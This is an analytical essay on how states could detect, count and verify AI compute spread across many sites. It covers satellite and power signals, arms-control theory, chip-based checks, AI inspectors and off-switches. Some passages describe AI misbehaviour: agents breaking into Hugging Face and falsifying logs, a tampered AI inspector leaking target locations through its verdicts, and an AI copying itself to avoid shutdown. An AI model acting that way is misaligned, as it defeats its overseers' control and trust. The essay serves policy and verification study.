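Iran's missing uranium would be far easier to hide than a large amount of compute. The 440.9 kilograms, stored as uranium hexafluoride, would weigh about 650 kilograms without its containers. A few vehicles could move it, and it needs no power. In their servers, 100,000 H100 chips weigh more than 1,500 tonnes and draw over 100 megawatts in use. A state can store them in a warehouse, but it can't train AI models with them there without that power. Uranium also remains usable however long it is stored, while chips fall behind newer ones within a few years.

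The demand for power also rules out a shell game like the MX plan. To hide a 100-megawatt cluster among 23 buildings, a state would need 2,300 megawatts of power connections and would leave more than 95 per cent of them idle. Moving the chips would interrupt the work, and a rival might identify the occupied building from its electricity bill anyway. But the owner can move a training run by copying the model to another site over the network. A state could therefore declare all its data centres and conceal only which of them were running its most important project. That would make it harder for a rival to stop the project without hitting every site. Rivals could still count the state's total compute, as they could have counted missiles under the MX plan.

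START I worked because mobile missile launchers could stay in declared garages most of the time and still move away if an attack threatened, whereas a declared data centre cannot be moved.

Limits on compute would also be more painful than limits on missiles, because they would reduce data centre owners' revenue. The superpowers gave up no income when they scrapped missiles under START I. But commerce brings some openness, since companies that sell computing have to tell customers roughly where their data centres are and apply for permits and power.

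Perhaps the biggest difference is that a data centre is in use all the time. An inspector who counts 200 missiles knows most of what matters about them, and they will be the same missiles a month later. Counting 200,000 chips doesn't show whether they are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a system that a rival would go to war to stop. START I could let inspections lapse during an emergency because missiles in the forest do not increase in number. If inspections of AI data centres lapsed for 100 days, a state could complete a training run without changing the number of chips that inspectors would count when they returned.

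## Finding and counting dispersed compute

Outsiders can already count the largest AI data centres in satellite photographs, much as American analysts counted Soviet missile launchers under START I. If a state replaced those data centres with dozens or hundreds of smaller ones, how well outsiders could count them would depend on how much weaker the signs of a data centre are at smaller sites.

### What a big campus looks like from outside

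Epoch AI maintains a public map of large AI data centres, compiled from satellite images, permits and company documents. It uses free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites, which are blurry but frequent, to see when builders clear the land and finish the roofs. Sharper images, at 30 centimetres or less per pixel, show the cooling equipment well enough to count the fans on each unit. Epoch AI uses the fans to estimate how much heat a building sheds, and so how much power it uses. According to TechSpot, the estimate can vary by a factor of two depending on how fast the fans turn.

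The biggest campuses are easy to spot. Colossus 2, in Memphis, draws about 1.2 gigawatts by Epoch AI's count and holds the equivalent of nearly 1.5 million H100s, about five times as many as the largest sites in Epoch AI's 2025 figures. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana covers 11 square kilometres. Campuses like these also need high-voltage power lines. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues (2025) note that even public satellite images show the lines to aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use comparable amounts of power. They doubt that any large data centre currently gets its power through buried lines.

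Infrared images can show whether a building is in use. Scher and Thiergart (2025) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that chips in a data centre run day and night, so the site may stay within a narrow range of temperatures. But they doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centres from other data centres.

Analysts therefore combine images with whatever else they can find. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an entry from Epoch AI's map. Epoch AI concluded that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips were running at one site because the turbines looked connected, there was little construction around them, and Elon Musk had posted relevant tweets earlier. This method works well when a company publicizes its work, but a secret military project would not make such public statements.

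In November 2025 the map covered an estimated 15 per cent of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. Epoch AI was looking only for very large sites and had only public sources, so an intelligence agency that looked for smaller ones, with better satellites and its own informants, should find considerably more.

### How the signs fade with size

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well each detection method works as a site shrinks from 100,000 H100-equivalents to 100. In satellite images, the most useful sign is the cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents usually has tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economic only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The building can be as small as 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them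 beside such a small building looks odd.

| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Typical cooling | Where else the same cooling is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger commercial buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43 per cent of American commercial buildings |

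The smallest of these sites fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, and from the side as well as from above, but they too show only the outside of a building. They must also fly over the country, either with permission or covertly.

Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre's power use is high and nearly constant, while that of most commercial buildings varies through the day. A utility would notice a steady load of 10 megawatts but could not tell from the load alone that it came from AI. Smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also use power this way, and the United States has at least 137 such mines. At 10 megawatts there are still few enough candidates to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of that size worldwide, probably an undercount because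 it missed many in China. The same study estimated that there were 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use that much power.

Power use also becomes a poorer guide to compute as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips become about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year. At that rate, a site drawing 10 megawatts would do roughly four times as much computing after three years but look the same from outside.

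Network traffic may be the one signal that dispersal strengthens. When a model is trained at a single site, the constant exchange of gradients stays on the site's internal network. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the traffic leaving the building to be modest and irregular. If several sites train the model together, some of the exchange has to travel between them. Epoch AI's plan for 23 sites would need 4,800 kilometres of new fibre, and the digging would be visible long before training began. Methods such as DiLoCo, which exchange results rarely, can use existing connections and would produce traffic that is much harder to detect. It is uncertain how much an intelligence agency could learn from that traffic, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate the size at which signals intelligence stops working.

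Ground sensors can pick up vibrations from compressors and fans, which makes them especially useful for underground sites that satellites cannot photograph. However, someone has to place the sensors close to the site, so states can use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country. States already use related methods to detect underground construction.

The effect of dispersal on detection by spies and informants is harder to assess. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a smaller site employs fewer people and attracts less public attention, so it leaves fewer traces. But a dispersed programme may employ more people than a single campus, because each site needs its own guards, electricians and technicians. If each of 500 employees has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of telling a foreign government about the programme, the chance that at least one will do so in a given year is about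 39 per cent. With 1,000 employees, it rises to 63 per cent. An employee who knew about only one site could still reveal that a secret programme existed.

The companies that supply generators, chillers and other specialised equipment may also know where a site is. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests using these suppliers' public statements and private records, along with news reports and social media, to decide which sites to inspect. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* likewise treats satellite images as one of several methods for monitoring an agreement.

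### Counting chips by their sales

A small number of companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so their sales records can show roughly how many chips a country has, even if no one knows which buildings they are in. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced more than three-quarters of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The rest belong to smaller companies and to owners it could not identify.

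Koopmanschap and Barten think much of this remainder can probably be traced too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest cluster a state could be hiding. The limit is loose because those chips are unlikely to belong to one owner, let alone sit in one place. It is more useful as a limit on the total number of chips in a dispersed programme, since it holds however many sites they are spread over.

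Sales records show who first bought a chip, but that buyer may no longer have it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations provide evidence for nearly 300,000, and the rest of the estimate allows for undetected smuggling.

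These chips are missing from American records, but the Chinese state isn't necessarily hiding them. Many could be in ordinary commercial data centres that foreign analysts have already photographed. The worry for monitoring is that the high and low ends of the estimate differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as the largest known AI data centre holds.

### How large a site a state could hide

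Scher and colleagues expect that other states could find sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within days or weeks. They expect the search to become harder as the permitted size of a site falls. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates fall between these two. They think others can find most sites of at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. They can't rule out a state hiding a site of 10,000 to 100,000, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

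The figure of 10,000 comes from a single open study, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program identified every data centre in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed the only four between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to establish the size below which the program fails to detect data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a more determined search might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research does not reflect.

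A site at this limit could do a good deal. If 10,000 H100s each performed about 10¹⁵ calculations per second, and the training run achieved 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the total would be

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵

That is close to what Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B, a leading open model of 2024, and about a fourteenth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. A state with only one hidden site of this size would therefore be well behind the frontier, and a secret project to overtake its rivals would need many such sites.

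### An inspector needs one site and an attacker needs most of them

Someone checking an agreement and someone planning an attack look for the same data centres, but the attacker needs to find more of them. One undeclared site is enough to expose a violation, whereas the attacker must find most of a programme's sites to disable it.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a state has 20 hidden sites of equal size, and a search finds each with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The chance of finding at least one is

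1 − (1 − 0.2)²⁰ ≈ 0.99

On average, however, the search finds only 4 of the 20, and the chance of finding at least half is about 1 in 400. The inspector would almost certainly expose the violation, but the attacker could expect to leave 80 per cent of the hidden compute untouched, too much for the strike to be disabling.

If the 20 sites were smaller and the probability of finding each one fell to 0.02, the chance of finding at least one would drop to 33 per cent, and the inspector would probably miss the programme too. But smaller sites hold less compute. If each is a tenth as large, the state needs 200 of them to keep the same total, and each extra site gives the inspector another chance to find one.

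| Hidden sites | Chance of finding each one | Chance of finding at least one | Average share of sites found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 99% | 20% |
| 20, each a tenth the size | 0.02 | 33% | 2% |
| 200, each a tenth the size | 0.02 | 98% | 2% |
| 200, each a tenth the size | 0.002 | 33% | 0.2% |

Dispersing a fixed amount of compute makes the attacker worse off in every case. It hardly affects the inspector if visibility falls in proportion to size, as in the third row, and defeats the inspector only if visibility falls faster than that, as in the last row.

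The evidence suggests that as sites get smaller, their visibility to satellites falls suddenly rather than in proportion to their size. An inspector relying only on satellites would have a good chance of finding each of ten sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might find almost none of a hundred sites with 1,000 each. Informants could make up for some of this, because their number depends more on how many people work on the programme than on the size of each building.

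An inspector's chances also improve with time. If the search in the second row is repeated every year with the same odds, the chance of finding at least one of the 20 sites rises to 87 per cent after five years. By then an attacker would know the location of only about two sites. But a five-year search is of little use if the hidden project needs only one year.

Inspectors and attackers both have to deal with false alarms. Suppose investigators examine 10,000 buildings, including the 20 hidden sites, and wrongly suspect 1 per cent of the innocent ones. If they detect each hidden site with the original odds of one in five, their list will contain about 100 innocent buildings and 4 real sites. An inspector with a right of access can visit all 104, but an attacker who bombed them all would destroy about 100 hospitals, warehouses and ordinary businesses to hit a fifth of the hidden sites.

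The attacker does better if one discovery leads to others. Sites may share a supplier, a power contract or a network link, and spies who find one site can follow those connections. If finding any site also gave a 50 per cent chance of locating each of the others, the attacker in the first case would know of about 12 on average instead of 4. About eight would stay hidden, but losing the rest might delay the project by months.

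All of this applies only to hidden sites. If a state declares its 20 sites, inspectors and attackers both know where they are, and an attacker needs only enough missiles to hit them.

### Arnold's case against counting compute

In the AI Frontiers essay on the observability of AI projects, Jason Ross Arnold argues that a state may count a rival's chips accurately and still learn little about how close the rival is to superintelligence. MAIM requires each state to recognise when the other is about to gain a decisive advantage, and Arnold thinks that compute, chips and data centres are unreliable signs of it. Advances that satellites can't photograph, such as new algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient ways to learn from data, could matter as much as hardware.

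His main example is DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 cost considerably less than American companies' frontier models and needed much less infrastructure, partly because of better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. Anyone who judged the company by the size of its data centres would have underestimated it.

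Arnold worries about errors in both directions. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and conclude that China was racing ahead, which could provoke sabotage and then retaliation. Or American spies might miss an important new architecture, and the government would fail to act in time. China's existing programme to build data centres in its inland provinces could easily lead to the first error, because its hubs could serve either purpose.

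He adds that progress may come too fast for spies to follow, and that development will be spread over many companies and worksites. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggested that AI-assisted verification could help once AI development needed less centralisation. Arnold objects that the necessary tools don't exist yet and might not arrive in time. He also points out that spying on a rival's project to judge its progress looks much like spying to steal it. A government that discovers foreign agents in its data centres therefore has reason to suspect theft. If a state expects sabotage, it also has reason to spread false information that makes its AI look weaker than it is.

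Hendrycks and Khoja give Arnold the same answer they give Rehman and colleagues, which is that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and not from MAIM. They think states would rather see and threaten each other's projects than compete in an all-out race that both treat as a national emergency. Governments are unlikely to accept verification without a strong reason, and the threat of sabotage gives them one. States would start by spying on each other, and could later add agreed methods such as location checks and AI-assisted inspections.

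This answers the claim that MAIM makes matters worse, but it doesn't show that a state could tell when to act. The better answer to Arnold may be that a rival's compute limits what it can do, even when it doesn't reveal what the rival is doing. The intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and Khoja fear would require enough chips to run a huge fleet of AI systems. A rival with 20,000 chips probably couldn't run such a fleet, whatever its algorithms. That limit becomes less reassuring as algorithms improve, and Arnold would keep tracking chips alongside talent, energy and research.

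Research is harder to monitor than hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check whether states are obeying limits on AI research, including a group for identifying covert projects. It ranks these candidate methods by an informal judgement of their costs and benefits, which isn't evidence that any of them would work.

### What the chips are doing

A data centre looks the same from outside whether its chips are serving customers or training a new model, and most of the traffic that would reveal a training run never leaves the site.

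In a large country, secret training on declared chips may be a bigger gap than hidden sites. Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggled chips implies that China has roughly 2 million H100-equivalents. If it declared that all of them were serving customers but secretly used 5 per cent for training, the secret project would have 100,000. That is as many as the largest site that Koopmanschap and Barten think a state might conceal, and no satellite search would find the project, because every building it used would already be declared.

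Dispersal makes AI training harder for a rival to monitor. When frontier training needed a single enormous cluster, a rival could watch the few sites large enough and worry less about the rest. If forty ordinary data centres can train a model together, the rival has to watch all forty. Reinforcement learning also looks much like inference, so even someone inside the building might struggle to tell them apart. Checks on the chips could help, but only with the owner's consent.

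### Rules written for one large cluster

Many proposals for controlling AI limit how much compute a cluster may have. Koopmanschap and Barten compare several, some of which express the limit in calculations per second. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ calculations per second, so the proposal by Andrea Miotti and colleagues would ban clusters above roughly 10,000 H100s and require a licence above 100. Anthony Aguirre's proposal would ban clusters above about 100,000 H100s and require a licence above about 1,000. Scher and colleagues would monitor anything above 16 H100s.

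When Google DeepMind published Streaming DiLoCo, Jack Clark wrote in Import AI (2025) that a lot of AI policy assumes the way to control AI development is to monitor large data centres and cloud computing, and that distributed training breaks this assumption. About fifteen clusters of 10,000 H100s, none of them over a 10,000-chip limit, could together match the compute used to train Grok 4 in 100 days if they lost no efficiency by being apart. With the losses that Epoch AI estimates for DiLoCo, it would take nearly thirty such clusters.

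Lawmakers could close this gap by treating clusters that work together as a single cluster, but they would need to know which sites were working together, and that cannot be seen from the buildings. A limit on the total calculations in a training run would apply wherever the chips were, but enforcing it requires knowing what the chips are doing. Lowering the limit for each site avoids both problems, but smaller sites are harder to detect. A site with 1,000 H100s looks like a hotel from above, and one with 16 can fit in an office.

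These weaknesses are easy to exaggerate. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (July 2026) notes that the largest successful decentralised training run had reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale. Ordinary phones and computers are a more remote worry. The essay cites *AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project that recommends a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence. *AI 2040* estimates that training one frontier model would take about 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, more than any government could enlist in secret.

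But the 0.1 per cent refers to chips scattered over the public internet, not to the frontier runs that companies have split between their own data centres. Rules based on cluster size are therefore likely to fail first for large, openly declared sites with fast links, long before anyone trains a frontier model in shipping containers. The large declared sites are also the easiest to find and count.

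Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips instead of data centres. Dispersal does not change the total, because each chip is counted whether it is in a campus of a million or a room of sixteen. Tracking works best for chips that have not left the factory. Someone still has to find out where the millions already sold went.

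## Agreements that have to cover dispersed compute

The simplest way to learn where a state keeps its AI chips is to have the state provide a list. But a rival's air force could plan an attack with the same list that inspectors use to plan their visits. This problem is much older than AI, and political scientists have worked out when it makes an agreement impossible.

### Enough transparency, but not too much

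In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though an agreement would save both sides the cost of arming. They find the usual answer, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state can prove it is not cheating by letting inspectors in. But inspectors also learn things that would help in a war. A Belfer Center notice for a seminar by Vaynman, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, mentions targets among the things that monitoring can reveal.

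Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. In each period, the first state can pay a cost k to try to arm, and it succeeds with probability λ. The second state detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher if inspectors are allowed in. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future periods, the first state has no reason to cheat if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

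S is the two sides' combined savings from the agreement, which is the most the watching state could offer as a reward for compliance. G is what the cheating state would gain from being armed, compared with being caught and punished. The bracket is the chance that the watching state finds out. It includes λ because the model assumes everyone notices immediately when the attempt succeeds.

Suppose a period lasts four months, λ is 0.2, k is 5, G is 100 and S is 30 (all invented numbers). Inspectors then have to detect at least 37.5 per cent of attempts. If cheating works faster, so that λ is 0.3, the minimum rises to 76 per cent.

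Besides this transparency requirement, an agreement has to meet a security requirement. The watching state must prefer keeping the agreement to using what its inspectors have learned, and the more they see, the better its prospects in a war or an arms race. If inspectors need to catch 37.5 per cent of attempts, but any access that would let them catch more than 30 per cent makes an attack too tempting, no agreement can satisfy both sides.

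One surprising result is that if inspections revealed nothing else of military value, the two states could always reach some agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. On this view, whether they can agree depends on how much a state must reveal to prove that it has complied, and the prospect of superintelligence does not by itself rule out an agreement.

Two of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. A state that secretly trained a dominant AI model would not have to reveal it. If success stays hidden, λ drops out of the bracket and the detection rate in the example rises from 37.5 to 50 per cent. The model also assumes there are no false alarms, but they would be common because the chips have so many innocent uses.

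Coe and Vaynman test the argument on arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

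### What a list of data centres gives away

An agreement that limited only the size of AI campuses could work like the warship treaties, since the largest campuses are visible by satellite. A limit on training would require more cooperation from the owner, because satellites can't show what the chips are doing. According to Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), technology with both military and civilian uses is also harder to limit because states don't want to give up the civilian uses. Enforcing a rule that let chips serve customers but not train large models would require telling the two uses apart inside the same building.

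A state that fears attack might spread a million H100-equivalents evenly across 40 sites, with 25,000 at each. It has promised not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and has to convince a rival that it is keeping the promise. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, the chips at one site would reach that limit in 116 days. If the state instead diverted 5 per cent of the chips at every site, and lost no efficiency by splitting the work, it would need 58 days. With all the chips at all 40 sites, it would need less than three days.

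A stricter limit is harder to check, because a state can break it sooner. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. One of the 40 sites could exceed that in just over a day, so an inspector who came once a month would have to rely on records of what the chips had done.

The state loses less by handing over its list if the rival already knows where the sites are. A site of this size draws about 25 megawatts, so satellites can probably find it unless somebody hides it, and its address gives away fairly little. Visitors who go inside learn more, because they can see which transformer or cooling pipe would be hardest to replace. If the state had put the same chips in 1,000 small buildings and relied on nobody finding them, handing over the list would destroy most of its protection.

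Inspections could also expose secrets kept near the chips. Coe and Vaynman expect this risk to be smaller in a country with a free press, where civilian firms own the sites, than in one where the armed forces own them and the government conceals much of its business. By that reasoning, the United States should find it easier than China to admit inspectors. But American data centres also hold the models China would most like to copy, so American companies could have more to lose from a visit.

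### Moving the chips to a few monitored sites

Scher and colleagues propose that states gather their chips in declared sites under continuous monitoring, except for clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents. A cluster of 16 would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ calculations, so the exemption leaves little room for cheating.

The state with 40 sites might move its million chips to four sites. Inspectors could then live at every site, which would make it much harder to hide a banned run at one site or the diversion of 5 per cent of the chips at each. But each site would draw around 250 megawatts, and unless existing campuses had room, the wait to connect sites that large to the American grid could be about five years.

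Consolidation would also undo the dispersal. The rival would gain more from an attack, while its inspectors would be learning how to carry one out. Consolidation therefore makes the transparency requirement easier to meet but the security requirement harder. A state that had spread out its chips because it feared this rival would probably refuse.

A variant of MAIM would keep compute vulnerable on purpose. An international organisation would run most of the world's frontier compute in a few secure facilities, which member states could monitor and, as a last resort, disable. A government might accept this if it feared a rival's AI more than an attack on the shared sites. But the arrangement would give no protection against a country that never joined, and a host state could expel the foreigners and keep the chips. Putting both rivals' chips in each building would help, since neither could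 then bomb the other's chips without losing its own.

None of these proposals has been implemented, and implementing them would require a change in US policy. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, President Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

### Declaring every site and visiting some

The state could instead leave its chips where they are, declare all 40 sites, and let inspectors choose a few to visit each month. An agreement could combine the list with a pledge not to attack the listed sites, as India and Pakistan do for nuclear installations. The state would have to rely on having too many sites to destroy, because data centres can't scatter in an emergency as Soviet mobile missiles could.

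The table gives the chance of catching a four-month banned run at one site, assuming that inspectors who visit the right site recognise what its chips are doing. The last column shows how many different sites inspectors would expect to see in a year of random visits.

| Sites visited each month | Chance of catching the run | Different sites seen in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 18 |
| 4 | 34% | 29 |
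| 5 | 41% | 32 |
| 10 | 68% | 39 |
| 20 | 94% | 40 |

In the earlier example, the inspectors had to catch 37.5 per cent of attempts, so they would need at least five visits a month. Suppose the state feels safe only while its rival has seen inside fewer than half of the sites. It could then accept two visits a month but not five, so the two sides could not agree on a number. The odds of catching a cheat are the same in each four-month period, but the rival keeps learning more about the buildings, so an arrangement that was safe at first might not stay safe.

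The state could cover sensitive equipment, keep visitors to a fixed route, or insist on inspectors from neutral countries. These steps help only if the state believes that the inspectors don't report to its rival. Iraq did not believe this in the 1990s. Inspections would cost little. Coe and Vaynman leave this expense out of their model because inspection budgets are usually negligible compared with the costs of arming or war.

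Inspectors have used this method at nuclear sites for decades, which makes it the most mature of the four designs, but no arms agreement has yet sent them to data centres. It also covers only declared sites. If a state declared 40 sites and hid five more, the monthly visits would miss the hidden five, though satellites or informants might reveal them.

### Checks built into the chips

A state might be able to prove what its chips have done without showing anyone the buildings that house them. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips should regularly store a short fingerprint of the model they are training. An inspector would later read the fingerprints on a sample of chips and ask the owner for a record of the training run. The inspector would check that the record matched the fingerprints, then repeat small parts of the run to confirm that the record was genuine. Nobody can reconstruct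 the model from a fingerprint.

The method particularly suits dispersed compute because the owner could send the sampled chips to a neutral laboratory, so the rival would not have to see any of the buildings. If the laboratory chose 100 serial numbers at random from the state's million chips, it would have a 92 per cent chance of including at least one that had worked on a banned run at a single site. If the run used 5 per cent of the chips at every site, the chance would be over 99 per cent. The fingerprints would stay on the chips, so the laboratory could still detect a run that had finished weeks earlier. Monthly visits would be far less likely to detect a banned run.

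Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a more ambitious device. A second processor would sit beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the device if anyone tampers with it. It could provide verifiable information about what the chip had done and restrict what the chip could do in future. For example, it might limit networking to stop chips from joining a large training run.

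Networking limits would be hard to set for dispersed sites. If each site exchanged updates to a trillion-parameter model once every 500 steps, at 5 seconds a step, it would send an average of 6.4 gigabits per second. Serving text to customers might take only 0.8 gigabits per second, if each of the 25,000 chips produced 1,000 tokens a second at four bytes each. A limit between the two would block that training run, but compression as strong as that used for Covenant-72B would cut its traffic to about 0.04 gigabits per second, well below the text traffic. The methods that make dispersed training practical would therefore let it stay under a simple bandwidth limit, so inspectors would also need a record of the work.

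Rival states would have to trust the device, and Aarne and Petrie explain that existing security chips are unlikely to be good enough, because manufacturers design them for lower stakes and rush them to market. America's National Security Agency is also suspected of deliberately weakening two encryption standards, and a weakness in a physical enclosure could be even harder to spot. Two hostile blocs could design a new device together, justifying each choice to the other. Or each bloc could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock if the two processors ever gave different results.

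That last arrangement could be dangerous for a state that fears attack. If the rival could make its processor cause a disagreement on command, it could lock the chips at all 40 sites at once without firing a missile. Aarne and Petrie see a similar danger in letting one bloc build the processor that governs another's chips, since hidden flaws in the licensing system might let the first bloc restrict those chips in unexpected ways. Identical security hardware in every chip could be a shared weakness that cancels the benefit of having many sites.

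Someone would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest cameras, resident staff from each bloc, and detailed tests on perhaps one finished device in 1,000. At that rate, if an attacker compromised 1,000 devices, testers would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. A thousand compromised chips would need about eight years to perform 10²⁶ calculations, so the tests are adequate for preventing large secret training runs. They would do little to prevent theft, because smuggling out a finished model may take only one compromised device.

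Aarne and Petrie hope a mature device would add only a small fraction to the price of a chip, and use 5 to 10 per cent as an illustration. They think a basic version could spread fairly quickly but high assurance would take time. Commercial security chips and open-source projects already provide some of the parts. No agreement relies on the complete device, and the millions of chips already in use don't have it. States would have to register those chips separately, and any smuggled ones would be missing from the register.

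### AI systems as inspectors

An AI system could inspect secrets that a state would never show to a foreign official. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang sketch an AI inspector that would read a project's code and records and give only a short verdict on whether the project complied. Before using it at the 40 sites, both states would have to examine the model and agree on its instructions. It would then run in each building on a sealed computer whose only outside connection would be a channel for the verdict.

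Nuclear inspectors have used simpler machines for a similar purpose. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe an example from the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. The banned SS-20 looked identical to the permitted SS-25 from outside, so experts built a detector that distinguished them by their neutron emissions. Inspectors could then tell which missile was present without much disruption to the missile base.

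A yes-or-no verdict reveals very little. If the AI inspector reported on each of the 40 sites once a month, it would send 480 verdicts a year. A rival that had tampered with the inspector could in theory use them as a code. About 40 verdicts are enough to specify a point on the Earth's surface to within roughly 20 metres, so a year's worth could reveal the locations of a dozen targets. But the code would require the inspector to report a violation about half the time, which the owner would be sure to notice.

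False alarms would be a bigger problem. If the inspector wrongly reported a violation in 1 per cent of its checks, the state would face about five false accusations a year. After each one, the rival could demand to send people in, and the state would have to reveal what the machine was meant to protect. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in a year below about 5 per cent would require no more than one false alarm per 10,000 checks on average.

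The owner could also mislead the inspector by withholding records or planting text written to confuse it. Tamper-resistant records from the chips would make this harder, so an AI inspector would work best with the hardware that Aarne and Petrie describe. The two states also can't assume that the inspector itself would behave. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in 2026 and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

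AI inspection is the least mature of these designs. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear verification depends on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check, and that AI has nothing comparable. Researchers can't yet look inside a neural network and produce evidence that all experts would accept. This is a serious problem if the agreement bans a kind of research or a dangerous ability, but less so if the inspector only has to decide whether a large training run took place, since the amount of computing is a physical quantity.

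Sending a sample of chips to a laboratory looks like the best of the four methods for the state with 40 sites, because it has a good chance of catching either kind of cheating and reveals the least about the buildings. The state would still need a way to show that the million chips in its register were all it had. Until chips with trustworthy records are widely used, it would have to choose between inspection visits that expose its sites and no agreement.

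### Stopping a system that runs in forty places

The same features that help a training run survive an attack make it harder to stop on purpose. If an AI system became dangerous and tried to keep running, its owner would have to shut down every site that held a copy. If each site's shutdown procedure worked 99 per cent of the time, the owner of four sites would have a 96 per cent chance of stopping them all. With 40 sites, the chance would be 67 per cent.

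If the shutdown failed at some sites, the owner could try again there or cut their power. There might not be time for a second attempt, though, if an AI system was copying itself to other computers. A single command to all 40 sites would be faster, but an attacker who captured the command system could then switch off everything at once. A state therefore can't make its computing easy for itself to stop and hard for an enemy to stop unless it can keep the enemy out of the command system.

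Some proposals would give rival states joint control of an off-switch. If either state could use it alone, each could disable the other's AI at any time, and neither would need missiles for a first strike. If both had to agree to use it, the state with the dangerous project could refuse.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of two states has an independent 1 per cent chance per year of triggering the switch by mistake. The chance of a wrongful shutdown is about 2 per cent a year if either state can use the switch alone, and 1 in 10,000 if both must agree. In a real emergency, the state whose project is at fault might agree to a shutdown only 10 per cent of the time, and its rival 90 per cent. If these decisions are also independent, a switch that either state can use works 91 per cent of the time, and one that needs both works only 9 per cent of the time.

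If more states shared the decision, a large majority could act over one state's objection. Aarne and Petrie consider both unanimous consent and supermajorities for changing the rules that chips enforce. Alternatively, the chips could run on a licence that expires every few weeks unless the parties renew it. The owner couldn't keep the chips running by doing nothing, but an enemy could shut them down by cutting the links through which renewals arrive. A state that had dispersed its compute to survive a war would be unlikely to accept chips that could stop working when the war began.

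A narrower switch that stopped only large training runs might be easier to accept. The chips could still serve hospitals, banks and other customers, so neither side could use the switch to paralyse the other's economy. However, it would not stop a finished model that had already escaped its owner's control.

### Where American and Chinese talks stand

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but they have not publicly discussed any of these designs. They held their first AI dialogue in the United States in September 2026, as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During President Xi's state visit later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. The next round was planned for November according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026),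 and by November according to the White House, as reported in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

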